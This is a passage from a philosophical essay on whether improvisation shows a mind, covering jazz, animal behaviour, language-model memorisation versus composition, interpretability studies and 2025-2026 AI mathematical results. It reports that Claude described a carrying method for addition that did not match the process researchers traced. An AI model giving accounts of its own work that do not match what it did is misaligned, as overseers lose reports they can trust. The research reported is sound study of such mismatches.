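One of Carruthers's arguments is that skilled actions are too finely detailed for the thoughts that are supposed to cause them. A saxophonist might think "E flat, then F", but she also gives each note an exact length and tone that she has no name for. An opponent could say that she imagines the precise sound in advance. Carruthers replies that people form images of their own movements by activating the plan for the movement, so the plan comes first and can lead to action directly.

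Another reason is speed. Parker sometimes played at 400 beats a minute, and at two notes to a beat, each note would last 75 milliseconds. Carruthers doubts that Parker had time to imagine every fragment in full before playing it. His doubt is convincing for single notes but less so for longer figures. A dozen notes at that speed last 0.9 seconds, and a player could well use that time to decide roughly where to go next.

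Carruthers also points out that improvisers often surprise themselves. People are surprised when something violates their expectations, including unconscious ones, so a player who is surprised by a phrase presumably didn't expect to play it. Carruthers admits that some part of the mind that cannot hear the music might have planned the phrase, but sees no evidence of one. A simpler possibility is that the player knew which figures he was using and was surprised by how they sounded together.

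Carruthers generalizes from these cases to a theory that all creative thinking starts with plans for action. People can activate a plan without moving, imagine the result and judge whether they like it. He thinks early humans did this when they made symmetrical hand axes about 1.4 million years ago. Every piece of stone has a different shape, so even an expert can't follow a fixed series of blows and has to try out the next one in imagination. When the plan is for a sentence, the person hears it in inner speech and so has a new thought.

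The theory conflicts with the standard account of speech, in which a speaker begins with a message and then finds words for it. Carruthers replies that a speaker often starts with something much vaguer. A man who meets an old friend may want to say something flattering and decide to compliment her new coat only as he starts to speak. That seems right about much conversation, though a witness in court usually knows what she wants to report.

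If Carruthers is even partly right, a criterion of mind shouldn't require a complete idea before the response, because that would exclude Parker's fast solos and much small talk. An improviser can use her judgement while she acts, or straight afterwards by keeping a lucky phrase and building on it.

### Judging what someone does with a stock

Pigeons, singers and saxophonists all improvise from stored parts, so having a stock of responses can't rule out improvisation. The criterion has to concern which stored items the responder selects, how it fits them to the circumstances, and whether it can combine them in ways it has not practised.

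None of these is strong evidence of mind on its own. Chance can easily produce recombination. Carruthers describes how a moth loops and tumbles unpredictably when it detects a bat's ultrasound, which is an excellent way to escape. The moth may never repeat the same path, but it would respond to any bat in much the same way. An endgame tablebase selects chess moves perfectly but combines nothing. The magpie that said good-day to its mistress had only one response, which fitted one occasion.

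An examiner can test for all three by changing something that matters and seeing whether the response changes with it. Cook and Fowler's pigeons mostly carried on as before when the box had spikes on it, though spikes matter to anyone who wants to stand on a box. Parry gave Avdo a story he had never heard, and Avdo adapted his phrases to it. Such a test is more informative if the examiner knows the repertoire, as Betty's examiners did not, because the examiner can then choose a change that no stored sequence covers.

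Musicians test one another in this way without meaning to. The pianist Herbie Hancock has often described a concert in the 1960s at which he played a badly wrong chord while accompanying Miles Davis. Davis paused, then played notes that made the chord sound right. Davis may have played those notes hundreds of times before, but he can't have prepared them for Hancock's mistake.

How strongly such a success is evidence of a mind depends on the range of things the animal or performer can do. Epstein's birds combined their skills after weeks of lessons he had designed around a single problem. Davis could also have left the stage, argued with Hancock about the chord and found his way back to the hotel.

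## Language models: stored text or composition

Epstein could list everything his pigeons had learned about boxes, but nobody can make such a list for a large language model. Developers train these models on trillions of words, far more than anyone could read, and most developers don't publish the training text. So when a model gives a fitting answer to an odd question, an observer usually can't tell whether the answer was already in that text.

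In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) treat Block's conversation machine as a *null hypothesis*, an unexciting explanation that researchers keep until the evidence rules it out. They compare it to Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology against crediting an animal with reasoning when something simpler, such as a reflex or trained habit, would explain its behavior. For a language model, the simpler explanation is that it retrieves stored text. If GPT-4 only repeated its training text, its good exam results would mean no more than those of a student who had found the answer key online.

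### Too many prompts for a table

The strict form of the null hypothesis, that a model looks up a stored reply to each prompt, is easy to reject. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word prompts. A model stores what it has learned in its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. A trillion parameters holding a few bits each can store between 10¹² and 10¹³ bits, so even at one bit per reply, a table would cover at most one prompt in 10⁶⁷.

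Even without the gibberish prompts, the table would be too large. Twenty words come to about 110 characters, which at Shannon's one bit per character makes 2¹¹⁰ ≈ 10³³ likely prompts, still about 10²⁰ times too many to store. Millière and Buckner (2026) accordingly conclude in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that models "are not Blockheads in a literal sense", using the common nickname for Block's machine.

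They take more seriously a subtler sceptical view, that a model stores a great many examples and handles new questions by *interpolation*, answering those that closely resemble questions in its training text. It would be unreliable at *extrapolation*, answering questions unlike any in that text. Cleverbot already worked by partial matching, and a language model might do the same with far more text and a much better measure of similarity.

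A model may also recite one answer and work out the next. Rejecting the null hypothesis for the model as a whole therefore provides little evidence about whether it recited or worked out any particular answer.

### How much text a model holds

In *How much can language models memorize?* (first released in 2025), John Morris and colleagues measured how much models can store by training them on random strings. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. Once full, the models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment on very small networks. That is what particular training runs achieved, so the networks might be able to hold more. The difference hardly matters for the argument about tables, where the shortfall is a factor of 10²⁰.

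Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 2.5 × 10¹¹ bits. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that models process. At four characters per token and one bit per character, that text comes to 6 × 10¹³ bits, so the model could store about 0.4% of it. A novel of 80,000 words has about 450,000 characters, so at one bit per character the model could still hold more than half a million novels.

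Some models do hold whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tests whether 14 models would continue passages from 200 books word for word for 50 tokens. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appear to have memorised most of several books and all of a few, but the amount varied widely from book to book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from two commercial models, obtaining 76.8% of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, though most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books yielded 10% or less.

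A search for exact matches misses some copying. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had almost no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. Larger Llama 2 models generally copied more than smaller ones.

A language model that has memorised novels may also be able to compose. An actor who knows *Hamlet* by heart can still hold a conversation. But when the model produces a fluent paragraph, it may be reproducing one that somebody else wrote.

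### Searching the training text

The direct way to check whether a model is repeating stored text is to search its training text for what it wrote. Outside researchers can do this only if the developers publish the training text. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, but these are weaker than the best commercial models. Researchers usually measure originality as the share of *n-grams*, or runs of n consecutive words, in the model's output that appear nowhere in the training text.

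Random typing would get an excellent score on this measure. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) therefore combines originality, o, with a quality score, q, using the harmonic mean:

novelty = 2oq ÷ (o + q).

Nonsense with o = 0.95 and q = 0.05 scores 0.095, while a decent text with 0.5 for each scores 0.5. An ordinary average would give both texts 0.5. Larger models and models with extra training after the initial stage scored higher on this measure, mainly because the quality of their writing improved. Another language model supplied the quality scores, which is a weakness.

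Counting n-grams can miss copying. If a student copies a page and changes every fifth word, every run of five words is new, although she copied four-fifths of the text. New phrases also aren't necessarily creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers read human and machine text and judged about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty not to be creative. These searches can show that a model isn't reciting, but they provide little evidence of how it produced its words.

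Asking people and models to invent words is an easier test to run. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, gave 24 students and 24 model set-ups tasks such as coining a word for a person who relies completely on chatbots. The models averaged 0.52 out of 1 and the students 0.48. But the students were not native speakers of English, a program marked the answers for originality, and nobody checked the answers against the models' training text.

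### Sums on a clock with 113 hours

Researchers have to look inside a network to learn how it produces an answer. The clearest case is a very small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues described in 2023. It adds numbers *modulo 113*, as if on a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112. On this clock, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is one full turn of 113 hours plus 37 more.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800. After about 1,400 passes through these sums, it got them right but did badly on the others, like a student who can only recite a multiplication table. Thousands of passes later, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply, until it got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

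By then the network was using trigonometry. Nanda and colleagues reconstructed its method, which in simplified form is this:

1. Turn each number into a position on a circle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Record the cosine and sine of the angle.
2. Combine the two positions using the school formula cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and the matching formula for the sine. This gives the position of a + b.
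3. For each possible answer c, calculate cos(w(a + b − c)). It equals 1 if c is correct and is smaller otherwise.
4. Do this for five different values of k, add up the scores, and choose the c with the highest total.

With only k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour on the clock 0.998, which leaves little room for error. With k = 52, one of the five values the network used, the neighbour scores −0.97. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed the parts of the computation that used those five values, but slightly better than the intact network when they removed the other values instead.

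The network had enough space to memorise every answer, but it stopped relying on memory during training. The complete table has 12,769 answers of about 6.8 bits each, or 87,000 bits in all, and the network has more than 200,000 parameters, so it could hold the table even at 0.8 bits per parameter. But it never saw 70% of the table, and the training procedure penalised large parameters. The circle method gets the same answers with smaller parameters than memorising does, so the penalty favoured it, and the memorised answers gradually disappeared.

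Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite this network against the claim that language models merely memorise. They call it a language model, but the label is loose because its training data contained no text. Its training also repeated the same few thousand sums thousands of times, whereas most of a language model's training text is used only a few times. The experiment shows that training can replace stored answers with a method for working them out, but not that this has happened in a chatbot.

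### How Claude adds and rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They built an approximate copy of the model from features that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer, and checked their findings by turning features up or down in the original model.

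When the model added 36 and 59, two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the total. The other dealt with the last digits, and included a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and favours totals ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97, the answer is 95, because it is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

The researchers call the last-digit feature a lookup table, and it does pair particular inputs with a ready-made result. But that result is only the last digit, 5, and the model has to combine it with the estimate to get 95. Levesque's pamphlet on addition also contained a small table of digit sums, and he still counted its user as adding. The last-digit feature was also active in text with no written sum. In one academic citation, it helped predict the year of volume 36 of a journal, which requires adding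 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found 95, it described adding the units and carrying the 1, as schools teach. This explanation didn't match the process they had traced. People's accounts of their own thinking can be wrong too, but a judge who asks a model to show its working may get an explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer.

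The researchers gave a language model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" were active before it had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, because it writes one token at a time. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. Across 25 poems, activating features for a chosen word made the model end the line on that word about 70% of the time.

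Rabbits and carrots are a common pairing, and the training text may well contain a similar couplet, so the altered lines are better evidence of composition. When the researchers chose a new ending, the model changed the earlier words to lead up to it, which it would not do if it were reciting a stored line. However, these are selected examples, and Anthropic estimates that the method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers have tried.

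### Changing a familiar problem

An examiner who can't look inside a model can test it by changing a problem it has probably seen. Suppose the original asks in how many orders five people can sit in a row. The answer is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and for six people the same method gives 720. If the five sit round a circular table instead, and seatings that differ only by rotation count as the same, the answer is 24. Anyone who uses the familiar method without reading carefully will say 120.

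*MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, applied both kinds of change to 279 difficult competition problems. When a small change made the old method fail, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and about 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new problems were harder. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) largely avoids this issue by altering only the variables and constants in problems from a university mathematics competition. The best model it tested, o1-preview, solved 42% of the originals, but its accuracy was almost 20 points lower on the altered versions. This drop is hard to explain unless some of the originals or their solutions were in the model's training data.

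Newer models have overtaken these scores. Both o1 models date from September 2024. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which the organisers had kept secret until the contest. The older results are still good evidence that familiarity can inflate a score, but they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

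Models can also pass a test because they have trained on it. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked GPT-2 how to fend off a bear with only some sticks, and it produced nonsense. Current models give usable advice, but their training text very probably includes Bender and Koller's paper.

Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling a network's training data. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses a network that learned Othello from lists of moves such as "F5, D6". Othello has four possible first moves, and the researchers removed all the games that began with one of them from the training data. The network therefore had no stored sequence of moves that could cover those games, but it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time in a test that included such games, compared with 99.99% for a network trained on all four openings.

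Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick ran a similar test in 2022 on a model that had already learned from ordinary text. They gave GPT-3 sixty examples that matched colour names to numerical codes, all from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three best guesses 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole system of codes, so that every pairing was wrong by the usual standard but similar colours still had similar codes. The model scored 36%. When they shuffled the codes at random, it scored 13%. A score of 34% is modest, but memorised pairs can't explain why the model did as well after the rotation as before it.

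Another controlled test uses grammar. Researchers train a network on sentences in which phrases like "on the table" describe only the object of a verb, then test it on sentences in which they describe the subject. Millière and Buckner report that in 2022 standard networks were almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures but failed almost completely at new structures. Later researchers traced much of the failure to accidental features of the test, and when they removed those features, performance improved significantly.

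Tests with invented facts have given a less favourable result. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, made up 500 facts and trained ten small models on ten wordings of each. One fact was that film director Paxton presented a new movie concept to producer Helen and actor Blake. The models gave the exact completion of memorised sentences 76% to 87% of the time. But when prompted for, for example, the director who had presented the concept to Helen and Blake, they gave the exact answer only 10% to 24% of the time. Training on some questions of this form raised the range only to 16% to 31%.

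Ma and colleagues conclude that current models rely mainly on superficial memorisation. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only models with at most 14 billion parameters. Their questions also required the models to recall facts from their parameters, which is harder than answering when the sentence is in the prompt. Still, Ma and colleagues show that a model can memorise a sentence word for word and be unable to use the information in it. The network trained on orbits had a similar problem with forces.

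### From composing to having a mind

Yetman argues that models sometimes retrieve text and at other times use *representations*, internal states that stand in for something else. In Yetman's account, a state represents a feature of the world or of the input if it meets four conditions:

- it carries information about the feature;
- the system can use that information;
- using it enables the system to behave reliably as circumstances vary;
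- the state is part of the mechanism that causes the behaviour.

Researchers found that an Othello-playing network had internal states recording which squares were black, white or empty. When they edited the record of a square, the network's moves changed to suit the edited board. Vafa and colleagues' Othello results suggest, however, that the record doesn't fully capture the game.

Some sceptics reply that models do *approximate retrieval*. Yetman illustrates this with a translator that stores "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*, and compares words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. It has no entry for "kitty", but "kitty" shares *ki*, *it* and *tt* with "kitten", so it answers *chaton*. Yetman responds that grouping inputs by shared features already involves representing those features.

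That is a fair point, but it makes representation very easy to achieve. The same translator would turn "kitchen" into *chaton*, because "kitchen" shares *ki*, *it* and *en* with "kitten". It represents spelling, and the sceptics' real complaint is that models group things by superficial features like spelling. The rotated colours count against that complaint, because the model had to use the relations between colours.

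The writer Ted Chiang described ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning that the model keeps a compressed copy and fills in the lost detail with plausible guesses. Yetman accepts the comparison and replies that compression is one way of forming representations. The network that added on a clock supports this, since it replaced thousands of separate answers with a short method.

None of these philosophers thinks that outputs alone can settle the matter. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who reaches her children's school from somewhere she has never started from before. She may have a map, or she may have tried every road or followed a habit of turning right that happens to work. The philosopher Alex Grzankowski argued in 2024 that researchers who test only a model's outputs are repeating the mistake Block exposed, and that they should study the model's internal processes instead.

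Yetman doesn't claim that representing something amounts to understanding it. Even a pocket calculator probably meets the four conditions for numbers. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar distinction. They conclude that language models meet all five of the philosophical conditions on representation they consider. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and a model's answers can change a great deal when someone rewords the question. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied answers, but they leave the question open.

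Bender and Koller's scepticism is about meaning. They imagine a clever octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. Then an islander invents a catapult and describes it. The octopus has never seen a rope or a coconut, so in their view it can't say anything useful about building the catapult, however well it knows the usual word patterns. This is a test of improvisation, and they expect the octopus to fail because its words aren't connected to things.

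Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what was producing the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They admit there is little direct evidence that language models do this. They also point out that some models now learn from pictures as well as text, so an argument that depends on a lack of sensory input wouldn't apply to them.

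Sceptics who say that models only interpolate have a different problem, because there is no agreed way to measure how far a question is from trillions of words of training text, and almost anything people ask resembles something in it. If sceptics look for the resemblance only after a model has succeeded, they can explain away any success, much as Skinner could find a stimulus for any remark after it was made. To avoid this, they have to say beforehand which questions are too far from the training text for a model to answer.

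## Discoveries credited to machines

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people know how to order it to perform. The argument from improvisation makes a similar claim about a store of responses, which can return only what somebody put into it, and Lovelace extended that claim to a machine that calculates.

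Ada Lovelace seems to have meant that people would always have to supply the Analytical Engine's method. She can't have meant that its results would always be familiar, because her notes set out the steps for calculating a sequence called the Bernoulli numbers, and a person can write those steps without knowing the next number. She also thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a form it could use.

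Turing replied to Lovelace's objection in 1950 that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He attributed much of the objection's appeal to the fallacy that all of a fact's consequences are obvious at once. He added that a machine might learn. Engineers could write a program for a child's mind rather than an adult's and then educate it, and its teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside it. Turing also compared minds to atomic piles. In a small pile, the reaction set off by an incoming neutron soon dies away, but above a critical size it keeps growing. He thought most people respond to an idea with less than one idea of their own on average, while a few develop it into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could do the same.

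Surprise alone is a weak reply to Lovelace, because someone who adds badly will be surprised by a correct total. Learning is a stronger reply, because a programmer who orders a machine to learn from examples hasn't specified what it will end up doing. Lovelace could answer that people still supplied the examples and the learning method, but parents and teachers also supply a good deal to children.

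### The Lovelace test

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test that they named after Lovelace. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they considered Turing's reply about surprise "mysterious" at best, because a machine can surprise people through a fault or through their own carelessness without originating anything. A machine passes their test if it meets three conditions:

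1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output is not a fluke, such as a hardware error, but comes from processes that the machine can repeat.
3. The machine's designers, or anyone with their knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

The third condition of the Lovelace test measures how much the designers know. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) reproduces a well-known example in which a change too slight for people to notice makes a neural network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. The network will make this mistake every time. If its designers can't explain the mistake, the network passes the test. It stops passing when somebody finds the explanation, although nothing in the network has changed. An explanation doesn't remove originality either. Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune was original even though historians can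 follow his calculations line by line.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that people originate something in nearly every conversation by producing new sentences that suit the circumstances. Whether a computer can originate something in this sense remains an open question, and the designers' ignorance doesn't settle it. It is more useful to ask of each claimed discovery what the machine started with, what it added and who checked the result.

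### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals thought a stone conceded too much territory at the side. Some commentators took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

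AlphaGo started with the rules and about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. One of its networks, trained on these games to predict human moves, estimated the chance that a human would play move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. A program that only imitated its examples would almost certainly have played something else. AlphaGo chose the move because it had also improved by playing against itself and, during the game, examined possible continuations and estimated who would win from each.

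The game's result was one check on the move, and professional players later studied and came to admire it. In Boden's terms this is exploratory creativity, because AlphaGo found something unfamiliar within a space whose rules it did not change. It is unclear whether AlphaGo passed the Lovelace test, because DeepMind's staff could look up the program's estimates afterwards but could not explain in ordinary terms why they were so high.

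DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had also given Lee's move 78 in the fourth game about one chance in 10,000 of being played. AlphaGo responded poorly and lost, two games after it had originated a move that no professional expected.

### Ten problems that were already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on his website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that the language model GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

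GPT-5's starting materials therefore included the solutions, and it added the connection between each problem and the paper that solved it. This is useful because papers on the same question may use different terms, and the mathematician Terence Tao considers literature searches one of the most valuable current uses of these models. But other people had written the proofs. The case resembles that of Betty the crow, whose wire hooks also looked like an invention at first.

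One way to rule out retrieval is to use problems whose solutions nobody has published. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, describes First Proof, a set of ten research problems that eleven mathematicians took from their own unpublished work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) adds that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. A correct answer can't be a copy of the mathematicians' solution, although it may still follow a published proof of a similar result.

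### The unit-distance conjecture

A stronger case followed in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For five points, the maximum is seven.

For large n, a square grid is a good start. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four others at the right distance. Every pair involves two points, so there are about 4n ÷ 2 = 2n pairs. A finer grid does better. Suppose neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart. Then a point five steps away in a straight line is one unit away, and so is a point three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point now has 12 others at the right distance, which gives about 6n pairs. By choosing the spacing carefully, Erdős got roughly

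n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent is always above 1 but gets closer and closer to it as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent a fixed amount above 1. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements that do.

Mathematicians disagreed about how much the model had added. SoylentNews (2026), in a copy of an Ars Technica article, reports that the model combined existing ideas from several branches of mathematics without introducing a new technique, and that people later cleaned up and extended the proof. Alberto Romero, in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, quotes mathematicians who saw original and ingenious ideas in the proof. These opinions are compatible if a new combination of old techniques can be ingenious, as Boden's category of combinational creativity allows. The result contradicted what Erdős and most of his successors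 believed, so the model could not have reached it by repeating the usual opinion.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that the announcement lacked controls. OpenAI had probably tried its model on many Erdős problems, and the company had not shown that older models would fail on this one. In an invented example, a system with a one in 500 chance of solving any given problem has about a 70% chance of solving at least one if it tries 600. A mathematician later got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, though he already knew that the conjecture was false, which is a large hint.

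These objections concern the model's ability more than the proof's originality. A proof nobody had found before is original whether it took one attempt or 600. But the number of attempts matters for predicting how the model will do on the next problem, which people judging whether it has a mind usually want to do.

The attempts can be inexpensive. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten further results on long-standing problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that customers would pay roughly $2,000 for the text the model generated to find the solutions, or about $200 per result. People then used the same model to turn its arguments into papers.

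### Disputes about what went in

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had shared its own findings about the system with Claude. As with Boden's twelve-year-old and her image of sleep, how much credit Claude deserves depends on what others had told it and whether that contributed to the result, which cannot be determined from the enzyme system itself.

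A similar dispute arose the same month over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations always have well-behaved solutions. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its model had settled the question. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that this took about 88 hours of work and 17 hours of checking. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his own progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), they were building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and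 Everyone Freaked Out*.

An outsider can search for a published source, as Bloom did. To trace an unpublished finding, someone would have to examine the model's training data and the records of what people typed, which only the company can do. The First Proof method also fails if somebody has already discussed an unpublished solution with the model.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the true success rate may be higher. An average result took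 about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI told Scientific American that most of the manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single copy of the model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions to the usual procedure. One is a paper on the Riemann zeta function, which people edited to make it more readable. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the prompt, which told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". Treating an open problem as solvable may help a machine for the same reason it helps a person. In 1939 the student George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics that he had mistaken for homework.

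Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who regards the claims about single prompts as unverified until other people can use the model. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts one day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. Reports differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's staff found the error.

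In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that about 42% of the main results had a computer-checked proof. Sutherland expects most of the others to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him, and that only one of those had a computer-checked proof.

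Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only the errors people have found so far. A wrong proof may still support the argument from improvisation if it was composed rather than retrieved from storage. Le Verrier composed his prediction of Vulcan, though it was false. Checking still matters because it is easy to write something new that only looks like a proof.

### What a computer check covers

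The computer-checked proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify that each step follows from the earlier ones. Lean does not verify that the theorem means what its author intended. If someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number, Lean will accept a very short proof, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number.

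A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen believes that the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Claude similarly gave the correct answer when it added 36 and 59, but described a method it had not used.

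The most thoroughly checked result so far came from Anthropic. The Riemann zeta function is zero at infinitely many points in a strip of the complex plane, and their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these points lie on the line through the middle of the strip, where the real part is ½. This conjecture is called the Riemann hypothesis. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed that none of the points has a real part above ⅞. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had developed the proof with Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean.

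International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and that other programs then checked the proof itself. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the result the next day. The theorem also implies OpenAI's weaker claim, since zeros on the middle line can't be beyond ⅞, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's own argument works.

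Claude's inputs included Alpöge's guidance as well as the mathematical literature. Alpöge said that he steered the work towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not decided by early December whether to award him the money. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

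### Interpolation and recombination

Budd and Scarfe argued in January 2026 that current systems cannot be creative in the way intelligence requires. They quote a textbook's claim that neural networks interpolate well within their training data but extrapolate poorly outside it. In their view, people understand old ideas well enough to develop new ones from them, while a network combines patterns without that understanding.

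Taken literally, interpolation means estimating a value that lies between known ones. With measurements for one to four weights on a spring, a prediction for two and a half weights is interpolation and a prediction for six is extrapolation. The distinction breaks down when each example consists of many numbers. Suppose a network has seen 1,000 examples, each with 3,000 independent numbers. On any one of those numbers, a new example falls within the range of the old ones with probability 999/1,001. The chance that it does so on all of them is

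(999/1,001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25%.

Nearly every new example is then a case of extrapolation, including the easy ones. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun made this point in 2021 and concluded that the geometrical definition is a poor indicator of how well a network generalises. Real data are less scattered than the data in this example, but their experiments on image datasets gave a similar result.

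The sceptics presumably use "interpolation" more loosely, to mean that a model's successes stay close in spirit to what people have already done. The 2026 proofs partly support this view. Researchers who studied OpenAI's proof of the weaker Riemann result found many familiar ideas. Combining them may count as interpolation in this sense, but people had failed to do it for more than a century. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that people had "toyed with" many of the ideas, but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

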